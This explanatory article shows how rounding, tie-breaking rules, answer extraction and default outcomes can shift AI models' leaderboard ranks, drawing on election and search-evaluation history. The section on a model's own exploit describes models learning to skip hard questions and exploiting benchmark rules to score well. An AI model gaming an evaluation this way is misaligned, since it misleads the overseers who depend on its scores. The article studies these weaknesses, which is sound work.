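# How tie-breaking, thresholds and rounding let AI models gain rank without improving

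## From a model's answer to its place on a leaderboard

An AI evaluation, or benchmark, is a set of tasks and a procedure for marking a model's responses. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their marks. Turning a language model's responses into a rank involves several small decisions: how to treat an unreadable answer, where to set a pass mark, how many decimals to print, and which of two tied models to list first. Most of these decisions are routine, but some can raise a model's rank even though the model has not changed.

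Rank matters because people act on it. Organizations use it to choose models, researchers cite it to claim the state of the art, and funders use it to judge progress, according to Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) in *SOTA or Luck?*. Investors have also put money into Arena, a ranking site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote. Arena had revenue of $100 million a year by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. By October it was valued at $3.1 billion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

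### From output to score

An imaginary model, Cedar, takes a test of 3,000 mathematical word problems. The evaluator sends Cedar each problem and collects the output. The evaluator already applies one rule at this step, a limit on the output's length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured how much that limit can affect a model's score. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,319 school-level problems from the GSM8K test. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 51.55% with 256 tokens, when 59.2% of its answers broke off before the end. With 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%. The model, the problems and the marking stayed the same. The limit acts as a threshold, a cut-off at which a small change, such as one more line of working, changes the outcome.

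The text around a question can also affect the score. Evaluators often put a few worked examples before each question and have to choose their order. Verma tried five orders of the same five examples on a sample of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and got scores from 35.8% to 69.8%. The order used in the source file gave the lowest score.

Next, code has to find Cedar's answer in Cedar's output. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same saved set of Qwen3-8B outputs, and the scores differed by almost 36 points. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%. Taking only the number after a special marker gave 87.87%, because the final value in some responses came later. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign, gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

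Some outputs yield no answer under any rule, for example because the model refused, returned nothing, hit its length limit, or rambled. The evaluation then needs a default outcome, which is the score it gives to such outputs. Evaluators commonly either count them as wrong or drop them, and the choice can change the score substantially. If a model returns 900 readable answers to 1,000 questions and 720 of them are right, it scores 72% when unreadable answers count as wrong and 80% when they are dropped. Dropping them also lets a model raise its score by not answering questions it would probably get wrong.

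*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) follows the dropping convention, which had little effect because it removed only 71 of 102,048 answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) assigns a default outcome instead, and this badly hurt the score of Gemma-3-4B-It, a small Google model. The code failed to extract an answer from 97.99% of the model's Korean responses, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. A better extractor brought the failure rate below 15% for every model, but the rankings barely changed. The correlation between the old and new orders was 0.99, where 1 would mean the same order, perhaps because a model as small as Gemma-3-4B-It belonged near the bottom anyway.

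Once the model has answered, the grader scores each question. Even for a word problem, somebody must decide whether "18.0" and "$18" match "18". Open-ended answers often go to a judge model, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Programming tasks are usually scored pass or fail, depending on whether the code passes a list of checks.

The evaluator then combines the question scores into an aggregate score, usually a plain average. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, writes the whole process as score = A(E(G)), where G is the generated text, E is the rule that reads and marks it, and A is the aggregation. A model's developer controls part of G, and the evaluator chooses everything else. There are alternatives to averaging, especially for leaderboards that combine several tests. One is the Borda count, a voting rule that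 gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. Its result can therefore change when someone enters a clone, a near-copy of an existing candidate.

### Three models with the same displayed score

Cedar has two rivals, Aster and Birch, and the three finish very close together.

| Model | Right answers out of 3,000 | Average to three decimals | Displayed score | Order of submission |
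|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 2,371 | 79.033% | 79.0% | third |
| Birch | 2,370 | 79.000% | 79.0% | first |
| Aster | 2,369 | 78.967% | 79.0% | second |

If the leaderboard sorts by the exact average, the order is Cedar, Birch, Aster. If it rounds to one decimal before sorting, all three have 79.0% and form a tied block, a set of items in a ranked list that share one score. An alphabetical tie-breaking rule then gives Aster, Birch, Cedar, which reverses the true order and puts the model with the fewest right answers first because of its initial. A first-submitted rule gives Birch, Aster, Cedar. Printing two decimals would remove the tie.

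Rounding can also make a gap look larger. On a leaderboard that shows whole percentages, 2,384 right answers out of 3,000 (79.47%) appear as 79% and 2,385 (79.5%) appear as 80%, so a one-question difference looks like a full percentage point.

Real tests often have fewer questions than this one, which makes exact ties common even without rounding. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, has 500 tasks, so scores can only move in steps of 0.2 points. In the snapshot Xu and colleagues analysed, the top two of 173 ranked models tied at 79.2%, having each solved 396 tasks. A mathematics contest with 30 questions allows only 31 different scores on a single run.

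The tie-breaking rule is easy to overlook because it may exist only in code. Arena, then called LMArena, published its ranking software with a short example that sorts models by rating alone. Models with exactly equal ratings would appear in whatever order the sorting routine left them. On its site, Arena gives each model a different rank and shows ties only in a separate "rank spread", the range of ranks that the uncertainty in the scores allows.

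Betting on the rankings has required more explicit rules for ties. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the rules of a contract on which model leads the arena, settles a tie in rank by the higher score, then by the number of votes, then by the earlier release date. For a similar bet on the end of December 2025, the Polymarket rules reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* settle a tied score directly by the alphabetical order of company names, so Google would beat xAI. The rules for a bet on the end of 2026, in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, first compare the unrounded scores and use alphabetical order only if those are also equal. The two Cedar orderings above differ by that same extra step.

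### How certain a rank is

Cedar and Aster are two right answers apart, and their order could easily have been reversed on another 3,000 problems of the same kind. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of scores compatible with the sampled data at a stated level of confidence, usually 95%. For a model with 79% right on 3,000 questions, the interval extends about 1.5 points to either side. Cedar's runs from roughly 77.6% to 80.5%, while first and third place are only 0.07 points apart.

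Comparing two models on the same questions is more sensitive, since the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Even so, this comparison doesn't show that Cedar is better. If Cedar and Aster disagree on 300 questions, Cedar is right on 151 of them and Aster on 149. That is a gap of 2, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses tests between pairs of models to build intervals for their ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. The intervals depend on what counts as a sample. For 15 models on MMLU, treating every combination of question and prompt wording as a separate observation gave 570,000 observations per model and a clear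 order. Treating the 57 subjects as the sample, which is the right choice for estimating how the models would do on new subjects, produced overlapping intervals, and three models could each be ranked fourth.

When scores are this close, small rules can change a model's rank. Xu and colleagues redrew tasks from SWE-bench Verified 5,000 times and ranked the models each time. The two tied leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, the third model came first in 26.4%, and 13 models belonged to a top group that the test could not separate. They also estimate that the leaders' score is 0.9 points too high, because a model that comes first on a noisy test has usually benefited from luck as well as ability. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points.

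Rankings are much more reliable when models attempt each question many times. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) had 20 models attempt every question from four mathematics contests 80 times and applied 72 ranking methods to the results. Using all the attempts, most methods came close to the ranking by average accuracy, and between 19 and 34 of them, depending on the contest, matched it exactly. A few voting rules differed from it much more. With one attempt per question, even the best methods reproduced that ranking only imperfectly.

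Arenas need a different calculation, because a vote between two chatbot answers has no right or wrong result to average. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a strength and says that model A, with strength a, beats model B, with strength b, with probability

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If a is 1.2 and b is 0.8, then exp(a) is about 3.32, exp(b) is about 2.23, and A should win 3.32 / 5.55, or about 60%, of the votes. Only the difference matters, so strengths of 5.2 and 4.8 predict the same 60%. The software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and these Bradley–Terry scores are rescaled to make the leaderboard. The site, originally called Chatbot Arena, switched to this method in December 2023 from Elo ratings, which come from chess and change after every contest. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives steadier ratings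 and precise confidence intervals as the reasons for the switch. Whoever runs the leaderboard must also decide how to count draws.

Close models are as hard to separate by votes as by a written test. If two models' strengths differ by 0.02, the stronger one should win 50.5% of the votes, and shrinking the 95% interval to half a percentage point either side would take some 38,000 direct votes. This is only a rough guide, because votes against other opponents also carry information. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model can enter the table once its rating has stabilized and it has at least 1,000 votes.

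That minimum belongs to the last step, publication, where someone decides which entries appear, when, and on what evidence. The person who publishes a score often did not compute it. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, examined 1,045 leaderboards and found that about 62% took in results that others had already computed, for instance in papers. Only 35% linked to a code repository on GitHub, so outsiders have little chance of finding out how most of them handle ties. The rules also change while a leaderboard is live. On October 26, 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes on images from the site's agent mode began to count towards its image ranking. A change like that can reorder models even when the models themselves have not changed.

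### Accident, developer's choice and the model's own exploit

From here on, a model gains rank without improving when a detail of the rules raises its score or rank while the ability under test stays the same. This definition excludes luck in the draw of questions and cases where a model saw the questions during training. Both make scores misleading, but neither results from a tie-breaking rule, threshold, rounding step or default outcome.

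Some such cases are accidents that nobody notices. Verma varied his extraction rules on purpose to measure their effect, but a team can do the same thing by mistake. If it reads its own model's answers with the last-number rule and copies a rival's score from a paper that used the marker rule, it will give its model an unintended advantage of two or three points.

A model's rank can also depend on which version its developer chooses to enter. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in 2025, the version it released was not the one that had earned the high place in Arena, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts on his weblog. This was possible because of a rule about what counts as the same entry. Arena now requires developers who list a model on its site before release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical.

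A model can also find the weakness itself, during training or in the test. Training that rewards high scores strengthens whatever behaviour earns them. If the default outcome carries no penalty for silence, a model may learn not to answer hard questions, and its developers may mistake the rising score for progress. IT之家 reports that AI laboratories discovered in 2026 that their models could score well by exploiting a benchmark's rules, without having the corresponding ability. It names neither the laboratories nor the benchmarks, so it is weak evidence for any particular case.

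Readers can rarely tell from the leaderboard alone which of these has happened. A model that skips hard questions because of a formatting bug, one whose developer deliberately trained it to skip them, and one that learned to skip them as an unintended effect of its reward would all show the same inflated average. Telling them apart requires the saved outputs and the training records, and usually only the developer has the training records.

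## What elections taught about ties, thresholds and copied candidates

Elections had trouble with ties, thresholds and near-identical candidates long before anyone ranked AI models. They are also easier to investigate, because governments publish the rules and vote counts and anyone can recalculate the results. Voting theorists have proved many results about when a tie or an extra candidate can change the winner.

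### A party with 4.97% of the vote

On April 5, 1992, Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, elected a new parliament. A party needed 5% of the valid votes to win seats, although the law exempted the Danish minority's party. On election night the Greens seemed to have exactly 5%. *Rounding error changes Parliament makeup* (Weber-Wulff, 1992), written two days later, reports that someone discovered after midnight, when the results had already been published, that the Greens had only 4.97%. The program that printed the percentages, which had been in use for years, showed one decimal place and had rounded the figure up.

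In the final count, the Greens had 74,014 of 1,487,909 valid votes, or 4.974%, according to Statistisches Landesamt Schleswig-Holstein's *Landtagswahl in Schleswig-Holstein am 5. April 1992* (1992). They needed 74,396 to reach the 5% threshold, so they were 382 votes short. Rounded to one decimal place, any total from 73,652 to 74,395 would have appeared as 5.0% despite being below the threshold. Comparing whole numbers avoids the problem. Twenty times the Greens' votes is 1,480,280, which is less than the number of valid votes, so the party is out. In its table of state results for 1992, the statistical office prints the Greens' share to two decimals and every other party's to one, and a footnote gives the 5% rule as the reason.

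The effect on the seats was indirect. The Social Democrats (SPD) won all 45 constituencies, but their share of the vote entitled them to only 38 of the usual 75 seats. The state used the d'Hondt method, which divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the seats to the largest results. The SPD kept its seven surplus seats, and the state added further seats in d'Hondt order until the party's 45 matched its share. This took 14 seats beyond the usual 75, as Statistisches Landesamt Schleswig-Holstein's *Statistische Monatshefte Schleswig-Holstein* (1992) explains, and produced a parliament of 89. Applying the same procedure to the same votes with the Greens included gives a parliament of 93.

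| | SPD | CDU | FDP | DVU | SSW | Greens | Total | Needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens excluded (official result) | 45 | 32 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 45 |
| Greens included | 45 | 32 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 93 | 47 |

On the final figures, the correction took four seats from the Greens and didn't change any other party's total. It also gave the SPD a majority of one, when the party would otherwise have been two seats short of a majority.

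Weber-Wulff is right about the majority but wrong to say that the recalculation gave the SPD one seat from its party list. The official tables show that all 45 of its seats came from constituencies, and its leading candidate entered parliament only later, to replace a departing member. She wrote before the final count, which may explain the mistake. Her message is also the main source for the printout story. *Disasters due to rounding error*, a list of computing accidents on a University of Texas website, repeats the story and cites her.

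### Winning by adding a near-copy

Rounding matters only when a party is very close to the line. The Borda count has a weakness that can overturn a large lead.

Suppose three voters rank A over B and two rank B over A. Each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, so A wins 3 to 2. Then a third candidate, B′, enters, and all five voters rank it directly below B.

| Ballot | Voters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B′ |
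|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B′ | 3 | 2 each | 1 each | 0 |
| B, B′, A | 2 | 0 | 2 each | 1 each |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins 7 to 6, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B. B gains five points because all five voters rank it above B′, while A gains three because only three voters rank A above B′.

More copies can overcome a bigger majority. If a voters prefer A, b voters prefer B, and k copies line up below B, the scores are

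A: a + ak
B: b + (a + b)k

and B wins once k is greater than (a − b)/b. With 90 voters for A and 10 for B, eight copies produce a tie and nine give B the win, by 910 points to 900.

Adding a copy works best when every voter thinks it is slightly worse than the original. If voters disagree about which is better, B and B′ split the points. In the five-voter example they have 9 in total, so a roughly even split leaves both behind A's 6. A developer seeking rank would therefore want to enter a weaker version of its model alongside the best one. The example matters for arenas too, because Bradley–Terry scores put entrants in the same order as the Borda count when every pair meets equally often.

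Copies have the opposite effect under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate. If A′ enters and takes one of A's three supporters, A drops to two votes and ties with B.

### Ranked pairs and its tie-breaking rule

Voting theorists call a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes an outsider's result or whether someone from the group wins. The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced this idea in 1987, along with ranked pairs, a voting method that nearly satisfies it.

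For each pair of candidates, the method counts how many voters prefer one to the other. It sorts the resulting majorities from largest to smallest and accepts them one at a time, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. Suppose A beats B by five votes, B beats C by three, and C beats A by one. The first two majorities put A above B and B above C. The third would put C above A, contradicting the first two, so the method skips it and A wins.

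Clones do little harm here because the method relies on majorities between pairs, and adding B′ cannot change how many voters prefer A to B. But when two majorities are equal, the method needs a rule for which to consider first. If B beats C by one vote instead of three, that margin equals C's margin over A. A then wins overall if B's win is considered first, and C wins otherwise.

A clone can exploit this. Suppose half the voters prefer A and half prefer B, and the method settles the tie by taking the possible results in random order. A and B each win half the time. Now A′ enters, and everyone ranks it directly below A. "A above A′" is unanimous, so the method accepts it first. It then draws from four tied statements:

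- "A above B" comes first a quarter of the time, and A wins.
- "A′ above B" also comes first a quarter of the time. A is already above A′, so A wins again.
- "B above A" comes first a quarter of the time, and B wins.
- "B above A′" comes first in the remaining quarter and leaves A and B undecided, so each wins half of those draws.

A's chance has gone from 50% to 62.5% because of a candidate that cannot win.

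Zavist and Tideman closed this kind of gap in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (1989) by changing the tie-breaking rule. Their version breaks ties using the order on a ballot, which the organizer can draw at random. A and A′ are next to each other on every ballot, so the drawn ballot places B either above both or below both. Half the ballots favour A, so A's chance returns to 50%. A fixed alphabetical order would not close the gap, because supporters of a candidate that loses ties to A could enter a clone whose name comes earlier in the alphabet.

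### When the organizer breaks the tie

Breaking ties with one ballot gives that voter extra influence, and breaking them alphabetically favours certain names. A neutral method, meaning one that treats all candidates alike, could instead try every order of the tied majorities and declare every candidate who wins under at least one order a joint winner. Tideman's original version worked this way.

The difficulty is the amount of computation, since ten tied majorities have 3,628,800 possible orders. Brill and Fischer proved in 2012 that deciding whether a given candidate wins under at least one of them is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Finding the winner under one fixed order is quick.

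*How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh, 2013) points out that many elections leave the tie-breaking rule unspecified or ambiguous, so an organizer who wants a particular winner can pick a convenient rule after seeing the votes. How hard it is to find the right choices depends on how often the voting rule needs a tie broken. If that happens only once, at the end, as in the Borda count and most other common rules, the task is trivial because the organizer can choose any of the tied candidates. If the voting rule eliminates candidates in rounds, an early choice affects later ones. The problem is NP-complete for several such rules, and it can be NP-complete even with two stages.

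Most leaderboards compute an aggregate score and sort once, so whoever chooses the tie-breaking rule after seeing the scores can easily rank any of the tied models ahead of the others.

### The value of a tie in Copeland's rule

Some voting rules have to deal with ties before there is a final score. Copeland's rule compares every pair of candidates and gives one point to whichever candidate more voters prefer. If they tie, each gets α points, where α is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance.

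In an election with four candidates, X beats Z and W but loses to Y, and Y ties with both Z and W. If a win earns 1 point and a tie earns α, X scores 2 and Y scores 1 + 2α. Z and W cannot win, since neither can score more than 1 + α.

| Value of α | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | X |
| ½ | 2 | 2 | tied |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Y |

X wins if a draw is worth less than ½ point, and Y wins if it is worth more. At exactly ½ they tie, so the organizer needs another rule, and the choice of rule can also affect the result. Second-order Copeland adds up the scores of the rivals each candidate defeated. X defeated Z and W, whose scores total 2 regardless of the result between them. Y defeated X, whose score is also 2, so X and Y remain tied. The Sonneborn–Berger system, used in chess, also counts half the score of every opponent a player drew with, which gives Y 3 and X 2.

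*Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) notes that researchers have used "Copeland voting" for both α = ½ and α = 0, while α = 1 is the system of the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull. Two people could therefore apply "Copeland" to the same ballots and disagree about whether X won outright.

None of this matters if an odd number of voters all submit strict rankings, because then no two candidates can tie. With an even number of voters, or with voters who may rank candidates as equal, α can decide the election. Mattei and colleagues show that an organizer who already knows the votes can find a suitable value of α, if one exists, by solving a short linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

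### Tactical voting and the single winner

Voters can also exploit the way a rule treats ties. Suppose five people vote for one candidate each. Two support X, two support Y, and the fifth ranks Z first, Y second and X last. If everyone votes for their favourite, X and Y tie on two votes and Z has one. X then wins under alphabetical tie-breaking, which is the fifth voter's worst result. If the fifth voter votes for Y instead, Y wins.

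Reversing the alphabetical order removes that incentive, since Y now wins the tie anyway, but it creates another. One of X's supporters can switch to Z, so that Y and Z tie on two votes each. Z wins under the reversed order, and X's supporters prefer Z to Y.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that no clever design gets rid of such incentives altogether. Their theorem applies to a voting rule that meets these conditions:

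- Voters may submit any strict ranking of the candidates.
- The rule always chooses exactly one winner, without using chance.
- At least three candidates can win.

Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins, or open to manipulation, meaning that in at least one situation a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

Plurality, Borda and Copeland can return several tied winners, so they meet the second condition only when combined with a tie-breaking rule. The theorem then applies to the combination. A better tie-breaking rule can change who has a reason to vote tactically, as in the example, but there will still be some situation in which some voter has a reason to do so.

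Majority voting gives voters no reason to lie when there are only two candidates. Honesty is also always best if the organizer draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, however many candidates there are. But a candidate with 1% of first preferences would then win 1% of the time.

Declaring a tie offers only limited protection against tactical voting. In 2000 John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz extended the theorem to rules that choose a set of winners. They considered two simple ways a voter might compare sets. An optimist judges a set by the candidate they like best in it, and a pessimist by the one they like least. Suppose there are at least three candidates and each can be the sole winner for some set of ballots. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying, then there is a voter whose first choice is always among the winners. Neither can gain by lying under a rule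 that elects everybody with at least one first preference, but that rule often narrows the field very little. In the five-voter example, a rule that declared X and Y joint winners would still give a pessimistic fifth voter a reason to switch to Y to keep X out.

These theorems apply only loosely to AI leaderboards, because they are about voters and developers are in the position of candidates. The nearest equivalent is an arena voter with a stake in one of the models, but that person submits single comparisons rather than a full ranking.

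### What it means for manipulation to be hard

Since some manipulation is always possible, computer scientists have asked whether it can at least be hard to carry out. They usually study whether a group of voters who know everyone else's ballots can fill in their own so that a chosen candidate wins.

Under Copeland's rule, the difficulty of manipulating an election depends on the number of manipulators and on α, the points each candidate gets for a tie. A single voter can quickly work out how to do it. *Copeland Voting* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2008) proved that with two manipulators the problem is NP-complete for every fraction α strictly between 0 and 1 other than ½. This was the first proof that a rule can be easy for one voter to manipulate but hard for a small fixed number of ordinary voters.

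Their proof depends on how a tie changes the rivals' scores. Suppose the manipulators turn one rival's win over another into a tie. The former winner loses 1 − α points and the other rival gains α. The loss is larger when α is below ½ and the gain is larger when α is above ½, so the two ranges needed different proofs. At α = 1 a tie gives both rivals a full point, so manipulators have little reason to arrange one. Later work proved hardness for α = 0 and α = 1 as well. According to *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, the case of α = ½ was still open in 2011. The gap is awkward because ½ is apparently the value Copeland had in mind.

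Other results also depend on how a rule handles ties:

- Organizers can try to change the winner by adding candidates from an unlimited supply. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) finds this NP-complete for fractions between 0 and 1, but easy at either end.
- Early proofs that many rules are easy to manipulate assumed that the manipulator's candidate wins ties. *Ties Matter* extends the method behind them to any fixed order of candidates. Under random tie-breaking, however, even a single voter faces an NP-complete problem with Copeland's rule, according to a result that Mattei and colleagues cite.
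- Voters may be allowed to rank candidates as equal. *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (2015) finds a case where this makes manipulation harder. It can make bribery, in which someone pays to change ballots, either harder or easier.

These results give weaker protection than they seem to, because NP-completeness describes the worst case as the number of candidates grows. Most real elections could still be easy to manipulate. With four candidates there are only 24 possible strict rankings, so two manipulators have 300 combinations, which a computer can check immediately. Faliszewski and colleagues acknowledge that several papers had already questioned whether NP-completeness is enough. The results also don't protect against an organizer who chooses α after the vote, or against a mistake like the one in Schleswig-Holstein, where nobody had to compute a strategy.

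### Ballot order, rotation and lots

Someone has to be listed first on a ballot even when nobody is tied, and the order can affect the votes. A voter with no strong preference may pick the first name. This effect is hard to measure if the same kinds of candidate always come first, for example because officials list incumbents at the top.

California provides a better test because it has drawn the letters of the alphabet at random before each election since 1975 to order the candidates. For statewide offices it then rotates the list, so that the first name in one Assembly district goes to the bottom in the next. In a 2008 article, Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai used this lottery to study statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, they found clear effects only for minor-party candidates and in nonpartisan contests. In primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose among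 candidates of the same party, every kind of candidate gained from being listed first.

A single random draw for the whole state gives every candidate the same chance of being listed first, but one candidate still gets the whole advantage. Rotating the order across districts divides the advantage among them. If being listed first adds two percentage points and four candidates each lead the list in a quarter of the state, each gains about half a point and the order has little effect on the result, as long as the advantage is similar across districts.

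Some jurisdictions settle tied elections by lot. In January 2018 Virginia's election board drew a name from a bowl to decide a seat in the House of Delegates, after both candidates finished with 11,608 votes. The Republican won, and his party kept control of the chamber by 51 seats to 49. A recount had put the Democrat one vote ahead, but judges then ruled that an ambiguous ballot should count for the Republican, which produced the tie.

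Breaking ties by lot gives no advantage to a candidate with an early name or a friend in charge, but a simple draw among tied names rewards clones. B has a one in two chance if tied with A, but only one in three if A's clone, A′, is also tied. Drawing a ballot at random and following its ranking avoids this, because the ballot ranks clones next to each other. The Schulze method, another rule based on comparing pairs, officially breaks ties this way, though Mattei and colleagues note that an organizer who could choose the ballot would take the one closest to their own preferences.

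## Tied scores in ranked lists, from search engines to recommenders, 2008–2026

A test of a search engine can need a tie-breaking rule for every query, because the engine gives each document a score and many documents may share the same one. The evaluator must put tied documents in some order before measuring how near the top the useful ones came, so the rule can change the engine's evaluation score even before it is compared with other engines.

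### Search scores that depended on document names

Researchers usually test search engines on a fixed collection of documents and queries, in which human assessors have marked the documents relevant to each query. The best-known of these tests come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Its standard scoring program, trec_eval, sorts each engine's results by score and orders tied documents by their identifiers.

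*Tie-breaking Bias in IR*, a short demonstration on the website of the French computing laboratory IRIT, shows how a document's name can change a system's score. Alice and Bob each retrieve three documents: an irrelevant one scored 0.8, a relevant one also scored 0.8, and an irrelevant one scored 0.5. The evaluation program, trec_eval, breaks the tie by document identifier. It moves Alice's relevant document, WSJ5, from second place to first but leaves Bob's, AP8, in second, so Alice's result is rated twice as good. Bob then changes his system. The new version retrieves the relevant document WSJ4 instead of AP8, and his score rises only because of the document's name. The demonstration accompanies a 2010 paper by Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues, who found that the tie-breaking rule could affect conclusions about which of two real systems was better.

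Ties were common in the entries to TREC's web search task from 2009 to 2014. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) report that, averaged over the six years, 77% of entries contained ties and 26% of the documents belonged to a tied block. The average block had 12.5 documents.

Sorting by identifier at least gives the same result every time. Lucene, a widely used open-source search library, instead breaks ties by an internal number that it assigns as it adds each document to its index. When several processor threads build the index at once, documents are added in an unpredictable order, so their numbers change from one build to the next. In *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, Lin and Yang (2018) built five indexes for each of seven collections and ran the same queries on all five. The evaluation scores usually differed in the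 fourth decimal place and sometimes in the third. The largest gap, 0.0058, came from a collection of tweets, which tie often because many have the same length. Lin and Yang point out that successive records on some popular leaderboards also differed only in the third decimal.

They broke ties by the collection's permanent identifiers, which makes results repeatable. This slowed simple queries by 18% to 26% and a more complex kind of tweet search by 90%. A document can still gain rank because its identifier happens to sort early, as in Bob's case.

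Averaging the score over every possible order of the tied documents removes the effect of arbitrary tie-breaking. Listing the orders is impractical, since 20 tied documents have about 2.4 quintillion, but *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores* (McSherry and Najork, 2008) gives formulas that compute the same average directly. For example, precision at 10 is the share of the top ten results that are relevant. Suppose eight documents, five of them relevant, rank above a tied block of six, three of them relevant. Two documents from the block fit into the top ten, and on average one of those is relevant. The expected precision is therefore (5 + 1) / 10 = 0.6, whereas a single arbitrary order could give 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7.

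McSherry and Najork derived formulas for six measures and timed them on 28,043 queries. The formulas added negligible computing time for most measures and about 25% at worst. They wanted the formulas for testing single signals, such as the number of links to a page, which give many documents the same score. In their own experiments, the order chosen for tied documents had changed which signal looked better. A decade later, Lin and Yang noted that these methods had not been widely adopted.

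### Hits@K, mean reciprocal rank and NDCG@K

Many later tests have exactly one right answer per question. The model scores a list of candidates, and the result depends on r, the rank of the right answer. Researchers mostly use three measures:

- Hits@K, or hit rate, is the share of questions for which r is at most K.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/r.
- NDCG@K, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, is the average of 1/log₂(r + 1), with 0 for any question where r is greater than K. If a question has several relevant items, the measure adds up a discounted value for each and divides by the best possible total.

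| Rank of the right answer | Hits@10 | Reciprocal rank | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.631 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.289 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.091 | 0 |

Hits@K changes only when the right answer moves into or out of the top K. The other two rise more when it moves from second place to first than with any other one-place move.

### How the right answer wins every tie

Test code can favour the right answer through a few ordinary steps:

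1. The code builds a list of candidates, with the right answer first and the wrong ones after it.
2. The model gives each candidate a score.
3. The code sorts the list from highest score to lowest, using a stable sort, which keeps items with equal scores in their original order.
4. The code reads off the rank of the right answer.

The right answer starts ahead of every wrong one, so it stays ahead of any that get the same score. A model that gives every candidate a score of 0 is a null submission, an entry that does no real work, yet it gets a perfect result on all three measures.

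The right answer can also land at the top of its tied block without a sort, because a common formula for the rank r counts only the candidates with strictly higher scores and adds one. Either method is harmless while ties are rare, so a team can use the code for years with one kind of model and run into trouble only when it tests another kind that produces many ties.

### From first place to last in a knowledge-graph test

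A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). To test a model that fills gaps in the graph, researchers hide the first or last item of a known triple and have the model rank every entity in the graph as a possible answer.

In *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) investigated why several neural networks for this task had large reported gains on one dataset and none on another. The published MRR of one such network, CapsE, was 61% higher than that of an older model, ConvE, on the FB15k-237 dataset but 3% lower on WN18RR.

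The explanation was tied scores. In one FB15k-237 example, a related network called ConvKB gave 8,520 of 14,541 wrong answers the same score as the right one. Across the whole test, an average of 125 wrong answers tied with the right one for ConvKB and 197 for CapsE, compared with 0.002 for ConvE. The code for ConvKB and CapsE put the right answer first among tied answers. Sun and colleagues measured how moving the right answer within the tie affected each model's MRR on FB15k-237.

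| Model | Right answer first | Random position | Right answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsE | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| ConvKB | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| TuckER | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| RotatE | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvE | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| KBAT | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

CapsE came first of the six models when the right answer was placed at the top of the list, and last when it was placed at random. KBAT had also reported a high score, 0.518, but most of that came from a separate bug that leaked test answers into training. Sun and colleagues fixed the bug before making this comparison.

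They recommend placing the right answer at random among the tied candidates, because a person choosing among equally scored candidates could only pick one at random. Putting the right answer last would count every tie as a loss. Some later researchers followed the advice. In *MLMLM*, Clouatre, Trempe and colleagues (2020) used random placement for a new language-model method and compared it only with results obtained in a similar way, even though they had found no tie problem in their own method.

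### The expected score under random tie-breaking

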